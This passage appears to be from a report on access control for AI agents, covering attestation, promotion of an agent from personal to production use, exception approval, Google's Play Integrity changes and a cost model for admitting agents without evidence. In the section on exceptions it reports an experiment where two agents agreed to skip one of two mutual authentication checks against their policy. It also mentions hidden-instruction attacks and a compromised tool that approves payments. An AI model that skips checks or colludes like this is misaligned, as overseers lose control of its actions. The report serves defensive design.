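This argument is convincing for a whole company but weaker for a single zone. A bank may need a year to find every agent it runs, while the owner of its payments cluster may admit only ten. The owner can meet the prerequisites for attestation in that zone by registering those ten, naming someone responsible for each and issuing their credentials, without waiting for the rest of the bank.

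Waiting also leaves a known gap, since Kurtz and Krawiecka themselves point out that an agent can present a valid workload identity while running a compromised model. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, told NIST that it expects attackers to target agents' cryptographic identities. Its members have a commercial interest in hardware protection, but the risk is real because a stolen credential is most valuable in the zones with the most sensitive data.

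The roadmap partly allows for this, and its position is closer to "register first" than to "wait two years". Kurtz and Krawiecka advise organisations to assess their capacity for hardware attestation in the second phase, and to prioritise agents that use sensitive data, cross organisational boundaries or run models whose origin software checks cannot verify.

CCC warns that some tool servers can install unsigned packages while running, which puts an agent's data at risk even inside an attested TEE, so an owner who attests early should block such installations. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest also fixing an agent's tools at the start of each session and including them in the hardware measurement. This is only a proposal, and it would not stop two approved tools from doing harm together, for example if one reads client files and the other sends email.

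A strict rule also shuts out sound agents that cannot yet produce evidence, and the owner has to weigh that drawback against the attacks the rule prevents. The best candidates for early attestation are small zones where one compromised agent could do lasting damage. For an internal help desk, a registry and short-lived credentials would be a better first step.

### One agent, from personal use to production

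In an invented example, an adviser at a brokerage builds an agent to summarise her own meeting notes. Her team starts using it to search internal documents. A year later, the brokerage wants the agent to answer clients' questions about their accounts. The table combines FSI-AgentGov's promotion criteria with the technical proof that a careful firm could add.

| Stage | What FSI-AgentGov requires | Technical proof to add | Who approves |
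|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A documented purpose and basic logs | None | Nobody |
| Team | A validated proof of concept, approved data sources, user training and an incident plan | The agent's own identity, with access only to the team's documents | Manager |
| Enterprise | Readiness tests, a security assessment, model validation and bias tests | A new credential, and evidence that the program, prompt, tools and host match the approved versions | Governance committee, with legal and compliance sign-off |

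The agent needs its own identity at the first promotion because it may have been working under the adviser's login. If it kept that login, no one could tell its actions from hers in the logs, and colleagues who used the agent might reach documents that only she may read.

At the second promotion, the firm has to collect new evidence even if nobody has changed the agent. Hashes of the team version do not describe the production machine, and a year of good conduct with colleagues is weak evidence of how the agent will respond to strangers, who may send it hidden instructions. The firm should also review the agent's permissions again. In a scenario from Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's minor tools can then change contracts and approve payments.

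Under FSI-AgentGov, policy violations can move an enterprise agent down to Team, and a security incident can move a team agent down to Personal. This reduces the data the agent may use, but it also relaxes the controls on it. The agent could end up in Personal, with 30-day logs and no required oversight, just when investigators need more records. A firm should suspend the agent, withdraw its access and preserve its logs before moving it down.

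### Who can grant exceptions

*Zones and Tiers* names an approver for each zone but has no procedure for exceptions. Its approval rules and the legal duties it cites suggest the following answers.

| Request | Who could grant it |
|---|---|
| Run a team agent outside a managed environment | The manager, since the environment is only recommended |
| Run an enterprise agent outside a managed environment | Nobody, unless the firm changes its own rule |
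| Keep enterprise logs for less than 10 years | The governance committee, down to the legal minimum |
| Keep records for less than the legal minimum | Nobody at the firm |
| Admit an agent without attestation to a zone that requires it | Only someone whom the firm's policy has already authorised |

A firm has to separate its own rules from the law, as the retention periods for logs show. The framework sets a ten-year period, but the legal minimums it cites are three years for communications, five for records under derivatives rules and six for financial-governance records. The committee can shorten the ten-year period only as far as the legal minimum for each type of record.

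An agent should never grant itself an exception. The six agencies advise that system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents must not change their own privileges. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other but, in one run, agreed to skip one of the two checks, against their stated policy. The gateway therefore has to enforce the rule outside the language model, as ATI does.

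NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, which is a risk if a person must approve every case of missing evidence. A written exception works better if it names the agent, the missing evidence, the reason, the approver and an expiry date. The brokerage could, for example, let its agent answer general questions for 30 days without hardware evidence but keep it away from client accounts. The gateway would refuse the agent on day 31 unless someone renewed the exception.

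## What happens when the level is raised: phones and a worked calculation

The brokerage's gateway would refuse its agent on day 31 even if the agent were sound. An owner considering a stricter rule needs to know how often sound agents will be refused, but no regime for AI agents has published figures from live use. The evidence from phones is better. Many banking and government apps already use attestation to check Android phones, and in May 2025 Google made its highest attestation grade harder to earn and estimated the effect.

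Google's Play Integrity API lets developers find out what kind of device their app is running on. Unlike most of the systems for AI agents, it is a finished product in wide use.

In RFC 9334's terms, the phone is the attester, Google is the verifier and the app's own server is the relying party. The app requests a verdict, usually when the user is about to do something worth protecting, and attaches a nonce or a hash of the request. Google evaluates signals from the phone and returns a token, which the app passes to its server. The server checks that the token is recent and belongs to this app and this request before reading the verdict. The best signals come from a key that Google provisions in the phone's protected hardware, which can sign a report on how the phone started up.

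### Basic, device and strong

Google grades phones with three labels, which it defines in Android Developers' *Integrity verdicts*.

| Label | What it proves on Android 13 and later | What it proves on Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The phone has an attestation key that leads back to Google; its software may be modified | The phone passes basic system checks; its software may be modified |
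| Device | The hardware confirms a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android | The phone is genuine and certified, by hardware proof if available and software checks if not |
| Strong | The same as device, plus security updates from the last year for every part of the system | The hardware confirms a sound start-up; updates don't matter |

A phone gets every label it qualifies for. A phone that shows signs of attack, or an emulator running on a computer, may get none. Google returns only the device label by default, so developers who want the other two must opt in.

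A "strong" label provides less assurance on older versions of Android. In Android Developers' *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, Google treats a strong label on Android 12 or earlier as equivalent to a device label on Android 13 or later. A server that requires a strong label without checking the version could admit an Android 11 phone that hasn't been updated for years and refuse an Android 14 phone whose last update came out 13 months ago. Google recommends checking the Android version along with the label.

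### How apps choose a level

Developers decide how to respond to the API's verdicts, since the API itself blocks nobody. Google suggests four responses: allow, allow with limits, allow with limits after a CAPTCHA, and deny. A bank might refuse any phone without the device label, while a game might put less trusted phones together on one multiplayer server. Some developers only collect the verdicts for analysis.

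Google advises developers to start that way and find out what their users' phones return before enforcing anything. Its reports break down the verdicts by country, Android version and app version. But according to Android Developers' *Additional tools and support*, the reports do not yet show optional verdicts, so a developer considering the strong label has to use the app's own server to count the likely refusals.

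The evidence that enforcement works is thin. Google claims that apps with Play Integrity have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps, a figure that 9to5Google (2024) repeats. Developers who adopt the API probably take other precautions too, so attestation may not explain all of the difference. The figure also doesn't show how many honest users the checks blocked.

### What changed in May 2025

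Google announced the change in December 2024 and moved all apps to the new verdicts automatically in May 2025. Until then, developers could decide whether to enforce hardware-backed signals, according to Android Authority. Every label now requires these signals on Android 13 and later. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives Google's estimates of the effect.

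| Verdict | New condition | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An attestation key in the hardware | 0.4% |
| Device | Hardware proof of a verified start-up | 0.4% |
| Strong | A security update within the last year | 14.5% |
| Licence for the app | Google Play must have installed or updated the app | 2.5% |
| Responses with optional signals | Google Play must have installed or updated the app | 7% |

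The licence condition applies from Android 6 onwards and the others from Android 13. The estimates are averages, and Google warns that individual apps may have seen larger or smaller changes. They also don't distinguish compromised phones from uncompromised ones. A phone that loses its strong label because its last update is 13 months old is more exposed to known flaws, but it may still be uncompromised.

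Almost nobody lost a label over the hardware proof requirement, because most newer phones could already supply that proof. The update rule caused nearly all the losses, since meeting it depends on whether manufacturers keep issuing patches.

A developer who already required "strong" got a stricter rule in May without changing any code. Any zone that borrows someone else's tiers runs the same risk, including one that admits only Tier 1 agents under AGTP. Google published code, though, that preserves the old meaning by accepting the device label on newer phones. Microsoft at first followed that guidance in Intune, its tool for managing company phones, and planned to enforce the new rule by 30 September 2025 (Bennett, 2025, *Changes to Google Play strong integrity for Android 13 or above*). That gave companies about four months to update or replace their phones.

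### Whom the checks shut out

People who replace their phone's operating system are the clearest case. GrapheneOS is an alternative version of Android built for security and privacy. It works with a locked bootloader and verifies its software at start-up, but it fails the device check because Google has not certified it. Google's payment app, Wallet, also refuses phones with a custom operating system, according to Punto Informatico's *GrapheneOS*.

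Google's reason is that it can vouch only for what it has tested. A certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests and follows Android's security and permission rules. If a phone earns only the basic label, Google offers no assurance about its security or privacy, and cannot rule out that the phone is acting as a proxy for a virtual copy of Android running elsewhere.

The GrapheneOS developers call their system "far more secure than anything they permit" and accuse Google of using attestation to lock out competitors. Google had not publicly responded when Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* appeared. The security claim is the project's own, but Google's definitions support a narrower complaint. The device label does not require updates, so a certified phone that is years behind on patches can pass while a fully patched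 GrapheneOS phone fails. Accepting the basic label instead does not solve this, because a phone with tampered software can earn it too.

An app can tell the two apart by using Android's hardware attestation directly. The app's server then acts as its own verifier, and GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends adding the official signing keys that GrapheneOS publishes to the server's reference values. The GrapheneOS developers prefer this to imitating a certified phone, an approach that would need constant repair, according to It's FOSS's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*.

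IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche* reports that six to eight companies have agreed to explicitly admit GrapheneOS in about 12 banking apps, and that the project estimates about 90% of banking apps already worked. The exclusion is therefore narrower than the dispute suggests, but it still affects customers whose only bank is among the other 10%.

Volla, Murena and iodé, three European makers of phones and operating systems, are developing UnifiedAttestation, an open-source alternative to Google's check in which members would certify each other's products. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* reports that the GrapheneOS team also objects to this scheme, because companies would again be approving their own products and shutting out others. A zone owner who joined a shared scheme for AI agents would face the same question of who decides which agents are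 approved.

Other people lose a label without having changed anything. A newer phone can no longer show the strong label to an app that came from outside Google Play, however well the owner maintains the phone. Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* warns that the change may also affect company phones that administrators enrolled by QR code or similar methods. The Android Developers Blog (2025) describes dialogs Google offers to guide users through regaining a lost label, including the strong one. These dialogs help users who have put off an update, but not those whose phone manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

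### Leaked keys and borrowed verdicts

Every label depends on keys in the phones' hardware. If a key leaks, an attacker may be able to use it to get a compromised phone through the check. If Google then revokes the key, the check may refuse sound phones that rely on it, because they can no longer prove they are sound.

Google adjusts verdicts when it sees evidence of a compromised key, according to the Android Developers Blog (2024). It can also issue temporary verdicts based on other signals while hardware proof is unavailable. Google tells developers to plan for revocations, and a zone that requires attestation from AI agents needs a plan too, because a single revocation could remove every agent from the zone.

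Attackers can get valid verdicts without a leaked key. Google warns that they commonly generate verdicts on real phones and pass them to bots. Google's main defence is to count requests. A phone that requests more than 50 standard verdicts for one app within an hour gets the highest activity level, which the developer can treat as suspicious. A feature still in beta also lets developers attach three yes-or-no marks to a phone and read them even after a factory reset, so wiping the phone doesn't clear an abuser's record.

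### Where phones differ from AI agents

Google tests phones, provisions their keys, runs the verifier and distributes most of the apps. No company does all of this for AI agents, so the accounting firm's agent may need evidence from a chip maker, a cloud provider and a model company. Reference values are also harder to maintain. One approved version of Android can serve millions of phones, while the firm's agent has its own prompt and tools, which may change every week.

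Counting requests also works better for phones than for servers running AI agents. An attacker needs more phones to get more verdicts, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent on one attested server. Fifty requests an hour from that server might be normal, and flagging the machine would penalize every agent on it.

A phone usually has a user who can press a button, install an update or visit a bank branch, but an agent that a gateway refuses overnight may have to wait until someone reads the log.

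For these reasons, 14.5% is not a forecast for AI agents. A hardware requirement would probably exclude a larger share at first, because most organisations do not yet use confidential computing in production.

### Why optional proof may not stay optional

An owner who worries about excluding sound agents could make attestation optional. But according to an argument from economics, optional proof may in effect become compulsory under some conditions.

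*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller can foresee this and so reveals the true number.

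In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is bad for the product, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The same reasoning can apply at a gateway. Suppose five agents have reliability scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and their operators can prove these scores for free. The zone gives more access to agents with higher expected scores. If nobody offers proof, the zone treats every agent as a 50, the average. The operators of the agents with 75 and 100 therefore prove their scores to get more access. The average of the other three is then 25, so the operator of the agent with 50 offers proof too. That lowers the average to 12.5, and the operator of the agent with 25 does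 the same. Only the agent with 0 is left, and the zone can infer its score from the missing proof.

The zone never required attestation, but every operator with something to gain provided it. KTP's Green Zones write the sceptical reading of missing proof into their rules. They give an agent without proof zero trust but still admit it.

### Where the argument breaks

Grossman states that his result fails if disclosure is costly. Suppose proof in the example costs the equivalent of 30 points of access. The operator of the agent with 100 still gains by providing it, because 70 is better than the average of 50. Without that agent, the average falls to 37.5, so the operator of the agent with 75 also gains, ending up with 45. The average then falls to 25. The operator of the agent with 50 would end up with only 20, so it does not provide proof. Three of the five agents remain without proof, and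 a zone that treated each of them as a 0 would be wrong about the agents with 25 and 50.

Milgrom's proof also requires that the buyer can detect when the salesman is hiding something, which a gateway usually can't do. If an agent arrives without evidence, the operator may be hiding a bad result or may have a server too old to produce any. A GrapheneOS user has good evidence, but in a form that many apps don't accept.

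Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A hospital that asked for "any two" proofs from a list would likewise get the two most favourable to the agent, so it should name the proofs it wants.

### One thousand agents

An invented case shows how much inability matters. Suppose 1,000 agents want to enter a zone, 10 of them compromised and 990 sound. Attestation stops 8 of the compromised agents, along with 15% of the sound ones, which cannot produce acceptable evidence:

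0.15 × 990 = 148.5.

The figure includes half an agent because it is an average over many such groups. The 15% is an assumption, though it is close to the estimated fall in strong labels in 2025.

Of the 156.5 agents without evidence, 8 are compromised, or about 5%. Of the 843.5 that pass, 2 are compromised, or about 0.24%. An agent without evidence is therefore about 22 times as likely to be compromised as one that passes, so missing evidence is a reason for suspicion. But about 95% of the agents without evidence are sound. If every sound agent could attest, only the 8 compromised agents would lack evidence, and extreme scepticism towards agents without evidence would always be correct.

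The zone's owner can give agents that present no evidence full access, restricted access or none. The right choice depends on the stakes. Let v be the value of admitting one sound agent, and L the loss from admitting one compromised agent. Assume that restricted access preserves half the value of a sound agent and cuts the loss from a compromised one to a tenth, and ignore the cost of checking for now.

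| Rule for agents without evidence | Value from sound agents | Loss from compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Open entry | 990v | 10L |
| Restricted entry | 841.5v + ½ × 148.5v = 915.75v | 2L + 0.1 × 8L = 2.8L |
| Refusal | 841.5v | 2L |

Restricted entry sacrifices 74.25v compared with open entry and prevents a loss of 7.2L. It is the better choice when

7.2L > 74.25v, or L/v > 74.25 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 10.3.

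Refusal sacrifices the other 74.25v but prevents only another 0.8L, since restrictions have already removed most of the danger. It is better than restricted entry when

0.8L > 74.25v, or L/v > 74.25 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 92.8.

So if a compromised agent does less damage than about ten sound agents bring in, the owner should admit every agent. If the damage is between 10.3 and 92.8 times what one sound agent brings in, agents without evidence should get restricted entry, which is how the hospital's billing network treats a recommendation. Above 92.8 times, the owner should require attestation. The next table gives the net result for three zones, in multiples of v, with the best choice in bold.

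| L/v | Open entry | Restricted entry | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **940** | 901.75 | 831.5 |
| 40 | 590 | **803.75** | 761.5 |
| 200 | −1,010 | 355.75 | **441.5** |

Without restricted entry, the owner would have to switch directly from open entry to refusal at 148.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 18.6. Restricted entry is therefore most useful for zones with moderate stakes, where open entry and refusal are both very wasteful.

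Two compromised agents still pass the check, so once L/v exceeds 841.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 421, even a zone that requires attestation loses more than it gains by admitting agents. Its owner would then do better to admit none, or to demand further evidence, such as a record of conduct.

### What moves the boundaries

| Change to the case | Restricted entry is best from | Refusal is best from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 92.8 |
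| 1 agent in 1,000 is compromised, not 10 | 104 | 937 |
| Attestation stops 4 of the 10 compromised agents, not 8 | 20.6 | 186 |
| Attestation stops 3% of sound agents, not 15% | 2.1 | 18.6 |
| Restricted entry leaves 30% of the loss, not 10% | 13.3 | 30.9 |

The number of compromised agents has a very large effect on the result, and it is the input an owner is least likely to know. The share of sound agents that fail is much easier to measure, by checking agents for a few weeks without acting on the results. That share can also fall if a stricter rule is announced well in advance, because operators who get full access without evidence have little reason to pay for hardware that produces it. A zone with an L/v of 30 should restrict agents without evidence, but not refuse them, while 15% of sound agents fail. It should refuse them once that share has fallen to 3%.

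Restrictions also have to fit the threat. Read-only access, for example, does little to prevent the theft of records. If restricted entry preserved half of the value but also left half of the loss, both boundaries would be at 18.6 and restricted entry would never be the best choice.

Firms' zone tables grade agents largely by the data they use, which roughly ranks them by L. The tables give less weight to v, so a firm may apply its strictest rule to an agent whose absence would harm the firm more than the attack it fears.

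The best choice also depends on whose value the owner counts. A bank that shuts out a GrapheneOS user loses some business, while the customer may lose the use of an account. Suppose L/v is 20 when v includes the customer's losses, so that restricted entry is best. If the bank counts only a fifth of v, the ratio becomes 100 and refusal looks better. The calculation also treats refusals as random, but in practice the same people or small firms may fail at one gateway after another.

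### When a zone should ask for nothing

Checking costs money, even if verifying a signature takes only a moment. Someone has to keep the reference values up to date, handle exceptions and help operators whose agents fail. Let C be the total cost of checking the 1,000 agents. A zone with open entry can avoid it, so restricted entry now has to prevent enough loss to cover C as well:

L/v > (74.25 + C/v) ÷ 7.2.

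If each check costs 5% of v, C is 50v and the boundary rises from 10.3 to about 17.3. At 20% of v, it rises to about 38.1. The boundary between restricted entry and refusal stays at 92.8, because both require the check. If each check cost more than 59.4% of v, restricted entry would never be worthwhile, and the owner should admit everybody unchecked until L/v reached

(148.5 + C/v) ÷ 8.

Checking costs also decide between optional attestation and none. Suppose the higher query limit at the hospital's supplier portal is worth an extra 0.1v for each sound agent but adds 3v to the loss from each compromised one. Giving it to everybody would bring the portal

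0.1 × 990v − 10 × 3v = 69v.

Giving it only to agents with evidence would bring

0.1 × 841.5v − 2 × 3v = 78.15v.

The check is therefore worth 9.15v in total, or less than 1% of v per agent. If it costs more than that, the portal should stop reading evidence and give every agent the higher limit.
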